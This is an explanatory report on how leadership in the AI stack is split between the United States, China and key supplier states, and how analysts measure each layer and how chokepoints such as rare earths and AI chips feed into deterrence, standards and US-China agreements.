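# Divided national leadership in AI: effects on deterrence, standards and agreements to manage risk

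## What the layers of AI are and why leadership in them is divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long chain of materials, industries and services, which analysts call the AI stack. No country controls all of it. Its layers run from raw materials and electric power through chips, data centres, models and networks to devices and applications, and each has its own suppliers, measures and leaders. In 2026 the United States leads in the most capable models and the computing power behind them. China leads in electricity, critical materials, the use of robots and device manufacturing. Several smaller states, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, make things that both powers need. How governments interpret this division affects what they build, what they threaten and which agreements they are willing to sign.

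### The AI stack, from minerals to applications

The bottom layer of AI consists of critical minerals and electric power. Makers of chips and electronics need rare earths and other minerals, which must be refined before a factory can use them. Most of that refining happens in China, even for ore from other countries, as Johannes Späth notes in *The Great AI Game* (2026). Electricity powers the chip factories and, much more conspicuously, the data centres. R. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, remarked in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that people in the industry now describe a data centre by the megawatts it draws rather than the number of chips inside.

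Making the chips that perform AI calculations takes three separate industries, usually in different countries. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and foundries, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufacture them. Foundries print the circuits with lithography machines, nearly all of which come from one Dutch firm, ASML. A data centre then connects many thousands of chips, and supplies them with power and cooling, so that they can work on one task. Chips, data centres and power together make up compute, the resource that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it at once.

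A model is a program that has learned from data how to write, code, recognise images or plan. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date. A developer can keep a model closed, so that customers use it over the internet on the developer's terms. It can also publish the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. This is called an open-weight model. Edelman compares using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and having an open one to getting the recipe.

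Networks carry requests to the model and bring back its answers. Devices such as phones, cars, drones and factory robots let the model sense and act on its surroundings. AI built into machines is called physical AI. Applications use the model for particular tasks, such as answering a bank's customers or sorting satellite images for an army. Deployment is the use of AI at scale in an economy, a government or an armed force, as distinct from its invention. Deployment also provides data for improving lower layers. For example, a factory robot produces data that its maker uses to train the next version. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls this loop a data flywheel.

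A shortage in a lower layer of the stack limits every layer above it. For example, a country may own the best model in the world but lack the electricity to run it widely. Späth concludes that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spent. Other states can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms.

### One race or several

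The US government describes AI as a single race. In *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 under the cover title *Winning the Race*, three senior officials compared the contest to the space race. They wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. President Trump repeated the idea in 2026, saying "whoever wins AI, wins," as Mint reported in *Trump and Xi may not resolve their AI rivalry*.

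Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the premise is wrong. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, he splits the competition into four domains: frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that the world adopts, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. He argues that an edge in one domain does not automatically become an edge in another, so each country could lead in different domains at the same time. He thinks the likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", meaning two dominant powers with different strengths.

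In July 2025, Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguished five AI races between the United States and China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to spread it through the economy, and to shape the world's technology ecosystem. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks both countries should avoid. That November, in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, he described to Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment a possible outcome in which American firms sell AI as a service everywhere while China turns AI into industrial capacity, much as the United States already dominates global services and China dominates manufacturing.

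The disagreement is about how far a lead at one layer carries over to the others. If a strong enough model can design better chips, robots and power plants, its owner may catch up at the layers where it trails, and there is really a single race. The record so far supports Kahl's view. The United States has led in models for years, but its robot industry does not match China's and its grid grows more slowly. Chinese factories, meanwhile, have not produced a chip equal to Nvidia's best. But models were weaker during those years, so this record does not rule out a stronger carry-over later.

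The body of the action plan is also less single-minded than its introduction. It identifies slow adoption, more than any lack of models, as the bottleneck in American AI. It also recommends work on the supply chains of American robot and drone makers and credits open-weight models with "geostrategic value". In practice, the White House accepts that there are several areas of competition, but unlike Kahl, it expects them to add up to a single prize. Späth takes a position between the two. He considers the contest between the United States and China a first-past-the-post race, but argues that all other states face a different contest, because open-weight models tend to catch up with the frontier within months and a state can get sufficient AI without building a frontier model.

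Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called it "the main battleground" of global competition, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply held in China than in the United States, where he often sees it as a justification that officials add afterwards. However, the two countries are pursuing different goals.

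### Why the leads fell to different countries

Private investment largely determines where AI advances in the United States, and a great deal of it has gone to frontier models. Federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, while private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*. Mint puts the private figure for 2025 at $285 billion. The leading laboratories want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, and they expect customers to pay for the best model on the market. American businesses already pay for licensed software, so paying for an AI subscription is familiar to them.

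Chinese firms cannot spend on that scale. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese policy focuses instead on spreading the use of AI. In August 2025, China's State Council instructed every province and ministry to work AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation (*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025). The council aims for the use of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

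A country could meet these deployment targets without having the best model. They are also easier to meet than they appear, because the State Council counts AI phones, connected cars and smart home appliances among the devices, so the ordinary replacement of old products will contribute to meeting them. Still, the policy is clearly pushing for wider deployment, and a follow-up policy for manufacturing, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, adds a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

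The emphasis on deployment suits China's existing industry. Chinese suppliers make the sensors, actuators, batteries and cameras that go into robots, and China's factories, which form the largest manufacturing industry in the world, are natural buyers of the robots. Chan expects physical AI to advance faster in China for both reasons. China also has an advantage in power because it builds and connects new generating capacity quickly, while new American capacity faces long waits for a grid connection.

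US controls on chip exports, in force since 2022, then made the two strategies diverge further. Chinese developers were short of compute, so they looked for ways to get more from each chip. Chan describes several of their methods. Some models activate only part of their network for each piece of text. Others store their parameters in less precise number formats, which shrinks the model but may reduce its quality. Developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Publishing a model's weights helps them cope with the shortage too, because a firm without enough data centres to serve the world can let users supply the machines. It also attracts developers who would never pay for a closed service. The State Council supports the practice and encourages universities to give course credit for open-source contributions.

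It is hard to establish how much of this the controls caused. China's 2017 national AI plan already stressed using AI across industry, and China has been trying to make its own chips for decades. Edelman asks whether American restrictions gave advocates of self-reliance in Beijing a victory they would not otherwise have won, and he doubts anyone will ever know. Relaxing the controls may not reunite the leads in one country. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, then the company's second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl expects such sales to divide the field further. American firms would keep the top end, while Chinese firms would have enough compute to spread cheaper models abroad and equip factories at home.

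This division has exceptions. Waymo and Tesla, both American, are widely considered the leaders in self-driving cars, which are a form of physical AI. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

### The states that hold key inputs

The American lead in chips depends on other countries, which a comparison of only the United States and China leaves out. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips (92%, by a 2021 estimate), and South Korea's Samsung makes most of the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that foundries use for the finest circuits. Chan also includes Japan among the economies that supply the industry's tools, chemicals and design software. The Japanese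 government wants a larger role and has committed over $16 billion to Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips.

Inputs like these are chokepoints because few suppliers control them and buyers cannot soon replace them. A small state that hosts a chokepoint is not always free to use it as leverage. ASML's machines contain American components, and the US government has threatened to withhold them to keep the Netherlands from licensing exports to China. Späth points out that China's control of rare earths is not subject to a similar foreign constraint. Simply counting the chokepoints each country has therefore overstates Dutch power and hides how much the American position depends on the continued cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments.

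China and the United States are both trying to reduce their dependence on chipmaking abroad. China is attempting to reproduce almost the entire semiconductor industry at home, which Chan believes no single country has ever done. The United States has promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for factories in Arizona. Those factories have drawbacks as well as benefits for Taiwan, because the island's role in chipmaking is part of its defence.

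### Deterrence, stability and risk management

Deterrence discourages an opponent from acting by changing what it expects to result. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm greater than the gain. Taiwan's "silicon shield" is an example. Even a successful invasion would be extremely harmful to China, because a war that stopped TSMC's production would do great damage to the world economy, including China's. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens abroad slightly weakens this protection, which helps explain why the company's most advanced processes remain in Taiwan.

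Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Kahl's example concerns the same island, where swarms of cheap, partly autonomous drones could prevent Chinese forces from landing. A commander who expects the landing to fail has little reason to order it, whatever the punishment afterwards.

Strategic stability means that rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for advantage in peacetime. Two nuclear powers have it when their weapons could survive a surprise attack, because whoever fired first would still suffer retaliation. Diplomats use the phrase more loosely. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Those terms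 do not address either country's military forces.

Risk management is more modest: rivals try to make a shared danger rarer or less harmful while they continue to compete. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the same summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. If an AI system from one country accidentally broke into a network in the other, officials could explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for an attack. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose.

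### Three questions

When leadership is divided, the two sides depend on each other, so each has something to lose from conflict, which should restrain both. But a government that expects its rival's lead to become permanent may prefer to act early. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* raises the possibility of Chinese strikes or cyberattacks on American data centres for this reason.

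The White House expects whoever owns the largest AI ecosystem to set the standards by which the rest of the world builds and uses AI, but which ecosystem is largest depends on the measure. American closed models earn far more money, while Chinese open-weight models have drawn more downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

The United States and China, as unequal leaders in AI, have few precedents for agreement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) describes this as their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. The September 2026 summit added a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Trump and Xi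 met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A more ambitious agreement would require the two countries to trade concessions that can't be measured in the same unit, such as access to chips for supplies of rare earths.

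## How to measure who leads at each layer

Which country leads in AI depends heavily on what one counts. The Federal Reserve (2025) compared several international indices. The United States ranked first and China second on Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. On Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are for AI, the United States was again first, but China was 23rd. On the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation index, they ranked third and eleventh. Each index combines many indicators into one number per country, so it is little help in judging whether China could manage without American chips, or the United States without Chinese magnets. Answering those questions requires measuring each layer separately.

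### A procedure in five steps

1. Fix the layers before looking at any data.
2. Choose a measure for each layer that suits the decision at hand.
3. Choose the unit: a country or a bloc, the place where a factory stands or the nationality of its owner, a total or a figure per person.
4. Date the figure, and separate what exists from what someone has announced.
5. Find another reasonable measure and see whether it reverses the ranking. If it does, report both.

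The choice of layers to measure can determine which country appears to lead. Rhodium Group, a research firm, complains in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that American debate tends to cover only chips, models and applications. American firms do well in those layers. In the *AI Competitiveness Framework* from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, analysts first define the scope of the assessment, then identify drivers and signals of competitiveness, and only then turn to the data.

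Industrial robots show how the steps work. The layer is devices, the measure might be the number of robots in operation, the unit is the country and the date is 2024. China had 2,027,200 factory robots and the United States 393,700, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Chinese lead of about five to one. But Japanese and European firms have traditionally made most of the world's industrial robots, so a count by manufacturer gives a different leader. The count of robots in operation suits a study of factory productivity, while the count by manufacturer suits a study of who could cut off the supply of robots.

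### Four kinds of measure

Analysts can measure a follower's lag in quality by counting the months since the leader first reached the follower's present level. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This measure suits layers where quality improves quickly, but it doesn't show how many people the follower can serve.

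Share of capacity is the part of the world's production or computing power that a country or its firms hold. It works well for refining, chip factories and data centres when the units are alike, but AI chips vary widely in speed. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 petaflops (2 million billion calculations a second) at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Counting each as one chip would make China look far stronger than it is.

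An installed base is the number of machines in use on a given date. It builds up over years, so it changes slowly and is a better measure of deployment than a single year's sales. But it doesn't show who made the machines. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese suppliers won a majority of robot installations in China for the first time in 2024, so many of the robots in use there are foreign-made.

Control of inputs measures how badly a producer would fare without a particular supplier. To assess it, an analyst needs the supplier's market share and also the cost and time of finding a replacement. Morgan Stanley estimated that without Chinese parts, the cost of the second generation of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would rise from $46,000 to $131,000. A supplier's share of the parts would not have shown the size of that increase.

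### An index of eight layers

Rhodium Group's index, published in August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to compare the whole stack. It has eight layers, each divided into parts. The main measure is supply share, the percentage of world production in each place. Where production data are missing, the analysts use the location of company headquarters. For a few parts, they add the size of the home market or a measure of technical capability.

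The analysts convert each percentage into a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). In the published examples, the score is the share multiplied by four. The United States and its partners make 98% of the world's ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, so they score 3.9 (4 × 0.98). Their average score across ten kinds of chipmaking machine is 3.5. The analysts average that with the scores for materials (3.7), older types of chip (2.0), leading-edge chips (3.6) and memory (3.1) to get 3.2 for semiconductors as a whole.

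The partners form a bloc that Rhodium Group calls the G7+, which consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The table shows scores for the United States alone, the whole bloc and China.

| Layer | US alone | G7+ (including US) | China | Leader, US v China | Leader, G7+ v China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | China | China |
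| Energy | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | China | China |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.6 | Nearly level | G7+ |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | US | G7+ |
| AI models | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Nearly level | Level |
| Connectivity (networks) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | China | G7+ |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | China | China |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 | US | G7+ |

On its own, the United States clearly leads at two layers and China at four. When its partners are included, the American side leads at four and China at three. The largest change is in semiconductors, where a near tie becomes an American-side lead of 3.2 to 0.6 because the partners add Taiwanese factories, Dutch and Japanese machines and South Korean memory. The lead in networks moves from China to the American side because most of the large Western suppliers of network equipment are not American.

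Which column to use depends on whether the allies are assumed to act together. The bloc score describes what these countries could do if they did, though Rhodium Group admits that their attitudes to China differ. The national score is more useful to a government planning for a dispute with its own allies. China's scores require no assumption about partners, and Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the stack.

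The index's semiconductor score has no component for chip design, where American firms are strongest, so 0.7 is a poor guide to American strength in chips. Simple averaging also gives lithography, where ASML has no rival at the leading edge, the same weight as wafer cleaning. The individual scores are therefore more useful for finding chokepoints.

The two sides' scores for AI models are also odd, because they add up to 5.4 and shares of one market can't total more than 4 on this scale. The total is higher because Rhodium Group combines the share of open-weight downloads, where China leads, with benchmark results, where it trails. The resulting tie doesn't describe the frontier or the market very well.

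A rival index shows how much the results depend on the design. On most indicators, the consulting firm BCG (2026) gives the country with the highest value a score of 1 and scores the others in proportion. The leader scores 1 whether it holds 30% of the world total or 95%, so the scale shows who is ahead but not who has a near-monopoly. The index also uses different components, which are capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It has no separate component for raw materials or device manufacturing, and the BCG Henderson Institute (2026) found that the United States had kept its overall lead.

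### Critical materials

China's lead in materials is the easiest to establish, because China leads on every reasonable measure. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that the International Energy Agency tracks. It has also supplied about 90% of the world's growth in cobalt, graphite and rare earths since 2020, so supply is becoming more concentrated. Its factories account for more than half of world demand for those materials and for copper, lithium and nickel.

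Small markets can matter as much as large ones. The world produces tiny volumes of germanium, a by-product of zinc, and China makes about 79% of it. Makers of fibre-optic cable need it for the glass core, and a rack of AI chips can require dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. Germanium would barely appear in a ranking of minerals by value traded, but a shortage could delay a data centre costing billions. New mineral supply is also slow to arrive. Rare earth mines outside China, for example, take about eight years to develop on average.

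### Electricity, and what Chinese chips can do with it

China generated 31.7% of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this total is a poor measure of a country's position in AI. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and China still trails the United States in electricity per person. A better measure is the power that will be left for data centres after other users take what they need.

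Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with American hardware. The estimate covers firm supply that costs $80 per megawatt-hour or less and would be left after meeting normal growth in demand. Much of it would come from coal plants, most of which now run less than half the time. On this measure China has more than double the American capacity.

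However, US export controls keep the best American hardware out of China. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from its Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. At that ratio, China's 280 GW would support only as much computing as about 110 GW in data centres with American hardware.

That adjustment removes most of China's advantage over the United States. Rhodium Group's energy scores allow a rough check, if they come from the same estimates. China's score of 1.6 corresponds to 40% of the world's available supply, and the American score of 0.6 to 15%. If 40% is 280 GW, 15% is about 105 GW. After the adjustment, the two countries would have power for about the same amount of computing, which agrees with Rhodium Group's conclusion that China could match the American total.

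The adjustment moves the G7+ as a whole ahead of China. On the same assumption, the G7+ has about 230 GW, compared with China's 280 GW before the adjustment and 110 GW after it. The index's energy score seems to use the unadjusted figures. With the adjustment, China's score would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the G7+ score would rise from 1.3 to about 1.7.

The result is sensitive to the ratio of 2.5, which comes from a comparison of systems on sale in 2025. China's power would be worth 140 GW if Huawei narrowed the difference to 2, and 70 GW if Nvidia improved faster and the ratio rose to 4. In every case China would still need the chips. Rhodium Group and Qian agree that the supply of advanced chips, rather than electricity, limits Chinese computing.

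### Chips and data centres

The United States held 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China held 15%, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, quoted by Rhodium Group. The estimate is more than a year and a half old, but spending since then does not suggest that China has caught up. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. In April 2026, Chan put planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that year at $650 billion.

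The BCG Henderson Institute nevertheless found China closing the gap in compute. The two findings are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear which country to count a chip under. Chinese developers rent servers in other Asian countries, and counting by location or by the developers' own investment leaves out this computing. The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers had been using much of it.

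Factory capacity shows how difficult it would be for China to replace those chips. TSMC can make more than 11 times as many wafers with its most advanced processes as Huawei and SMIC, China's main chip foundry, can with theirs. Rhodium Group expects China to make enough processor dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if few of the dies work and Huawei reserves most of the capacity for phones. If more of the dies work and Ascend chips get a larger share of the capacity, the number could pass 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than Ascend chips, in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

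Even 6 million dies would not guarantee 6 million finished chips, because each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and US rules bar them from selling it to China.

Two other accurate statistics make China look stronger. Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. Export controls had partly closed the market to foreign companies, so the 41% share is more evidence that Chinese chips replaced foreign ones than evidence of their quality. China also made 40% of the world's older types of chip in 2025. Those chips cannot train a frontier model, but a humanoid robot may contain about a thousand of them, so China's share of their production is the relevant measure for physical AI.

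### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months over that period. Estimates of the current gap also vary. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, put it at two to three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, while CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

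Much of the variation comes from the choice of task. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, nearly all of which are Chinese, lagged by an average of four months on its general index. It put the gap at 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September, and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.

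The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on hacking tasks and found that its lag behind Anthropic's models depended on the task. On short, narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises, where a model must carry out many steps in a simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The longer exercises are closer to what a real attacker does, so the seven-month figure is the safer one for judging the threat.

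The measured gap between models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The gap also depends on which older model is treated as equal to a new one. A reader commenting on the analysis calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro could be five months behind or eight to nine, depending on that choice.

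Percentages are the least reliable way to express the gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3% behind the leading American model on the LiveBench benchmark, by 81.1 to 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a difference of 28%. When the leading models all score above 80 out of 100 on a test, their scores can't differ by much.

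A reasonable working range for the gap in late 2026 is three to eight months. It is near the low end on general benchmarks with public questions and near the high end on private tests and long cybersecurity tasks. Tom's Hardware forecasts that restrictions on chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

Comparing open with closed models is also an imperfect way to compare China with the United States, because some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 model. A lag calculated from open-weight models alone would miss any closed Chinese model that was better.

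### Robots, drones and applications

China's lead in the use of robots is still growing, since it accounts for 54% of new industrial robot installations worldwide. But the G7+ leads in production. Rhodium Group gives the G7+ a score of 2.5 for industrial robots and China 1.3, even though its method partly accounts for China's enormous home demand. The G7+ lead is shrinking, because China's share of world robot exports has more than doubled since 2020.

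Humanoid robots have hardly any installed base to count. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, reported more than 5,500 shipments in 2025, according to Sunny Cheung's *The Deployment Gap*. Parts supply is a better indicator for now, and Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the humanoid supply chain.

China's lead in drones is much harder to dispute. China scores 3.8 and the G7+ scores 0.2, which correspond to about 95% and 5% of world supply. China's position in consumer electronics is weaker but has lasted. Its share of smartphone exports fell only from 50% to 47% between 2017 and 2023, despite years of Western efforts to move assembly elsewhere.

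Which country leads in AI applications depends on what is counted. Eleven of the world's 20 most used AI apps in June 2026 were Chinese and eight were American, but the American apps had more monthly users, about 1.4 billion against 1.3 billion. The gap is much larger among AI websites, where the leading Western sites had more than 15 billion visits and the leading Chinese ones about a billion. Chinese AI products are used mostly in China, so the ranking also depends on whether it measures total use or use in foreign markets.

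### Common errors

How much a seven-month gap between models matters depends on the use, though people often read a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. A company that wants to answer routine customer questions may gain nothing from the best model. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its spending on AI while its use grew, partly by sending its engineers' requests to cheaper Chinese models by default. In other work, a small gap matters a great deal. If only American models can find certain flaws in software, Chinese organisations cannot repair them until their own models catch up, and an attacker needs much less time than that to exploit them.

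Surveys of adoption are even less dependable, and three that CSIS compared gave different rankings. In 2024, the software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. In March 2025, McKinsey found nearly equal rates, 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. That November, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. These surveys asked different people about different things, and "using AI" can mean anything from one employee's experiments to a redesigned production line. Microsoft's figures alone support two rankings, because China's lower rate still means about 150 million users, compared with 58 million in the United States. Adoption figures also count an American firm that runs a Chinese model as an American adopter.

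Qian criticises the habit of treating ambitions as achievements and resources as capabilities. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced that the country would be able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots by the end of the year. That is a target for capacity and should be counted separately from Unitree's 5,500 shipments. Talent is a resource that analysts easily credit to the wrong country. Graylin points out that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. But Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Counting researchers by employer instead of birthplace therefore credits much of this talent to the United States rather than China.

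Qian asks what could change the race at the frontier, and she is right to discount electricity and factory deployment for that purpose. But both are central to assessing physical AI.

The last error is to treat a snapshot as a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead over Chinese models on LiveBench shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. If that trend had continued, Chinese models would have been ahead by the end of the year. But American laboratories released stronger models, and the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was wide in late November. This doesn't prove that the trend reversed, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

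The gap between American and Chinese models widens when an American laboratory releases a better model and narrows when a Chinese one does, so a measurement on any single day depends on recent releases. Careful testers can also disagree about whether the gap is growing. In May 2026, CAISI's results showed it widening while Artificial Analysis's showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Averaging over several releases, with the same tests throughout, is safer. The average still needs updating every few months, whereas shares of refining or of robots in operation remain informative for years.

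## How a lead at one layer becomes pressure on another state

A lead gives a state leverage over another only when the other state cannot easily avoid the threatened loss. The United States, for example, imports more than any other country, but it accounts for only about 13% of world imports. Edward Fishman (2026) points out in *How to Fight an Economic War* that when American tariffs cut into Chinese and Brazilian sales in 2025, both countries sold so much elsewhere that their total exports reached record levels.

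### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), starts from the shape of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, partly because a network such as a payment system is more useful when more people use it. A few nodes become hubs that handle most of the traffic. Firms create hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states. This is weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020) defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

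A state can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, it needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. In 2019 the United States and its allies met both conditions for SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, so they could monitor the traffic and exclude a country. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic but had no institutions for shutting other states out.

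Earlier scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence to be mutual and imbalances to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last, because a challenger must persuade many users to move at once. Their theory fits cloud computing better than minerals, because a rare earth refinery does not become more useful to each customer as it gains others. Dependence on China's refineries looks more like that of any buyer with no second supplier, and money and time could end it.

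### A test in five steps

Fishman sets three conditions for a true chokepoint: one state has a near-monopoly, there are no substitutes in the short term, and using the chokepoint hurts the target much more than the state that uses it. It also matters when the harm occurs and whether the threat can be repeated, which makes five questions in all.

1. How concentrated is the supply? In the chokepoints that states use most, one country or a group of close allies holds close to 90% of the market.
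2. How long would the target need to replace the supplier?
3. How soon would a cut-off hurt? Stocks and installed equipment can delay the harm.
4. What would the cut-off cost the state that imposes it?
5. Could that state make the threat again, or would the first use drive the target to other suppliers?

Face masks fail on the second question because the United States could expand its own production quickly. In January 2020 it bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American stores ran out when Beijing curbed exports. But within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

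The table applies the test to China's position in rare earths and the American position in AI chips. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) gives the refining share, and most of the other figures come from Fishman.

| Question | Chinese rare earths | American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 | Nvidia has more than 85% of the market |
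| Replacement time | About nine years for a typical new mine | Years, since China also lacks the best lithography machines and memory |
| Onset of harm | Weeks | Slow for AI developers, whose installed chips keep working |
| Cost to the imposing state | At most about $3.4 billion a year in exports | Disputed: from nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Repeatability | High until new mines and refineries open | Falls as Chinese chips improve |

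Restricting rare earth exports creates pressure faster and costs the exporter less. The US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. Even if the true loss were a tenth of that, it would be nearly 18 times what China earned from all its exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024.

The cost of withholding chips is harder to estimate. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that a US rule of November 2026 could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough unfilled orders to avoid any loss. If Nvidia is right, withholding chips costs little while they are scarce, and the cost will rise once supply catches up with demand.

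A chip cut-off can also work fast when the target is a manufacturer. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying Qualcomm chips and other American inputs. ZTE needed a constant supply of parts for new products, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. It survived because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve.

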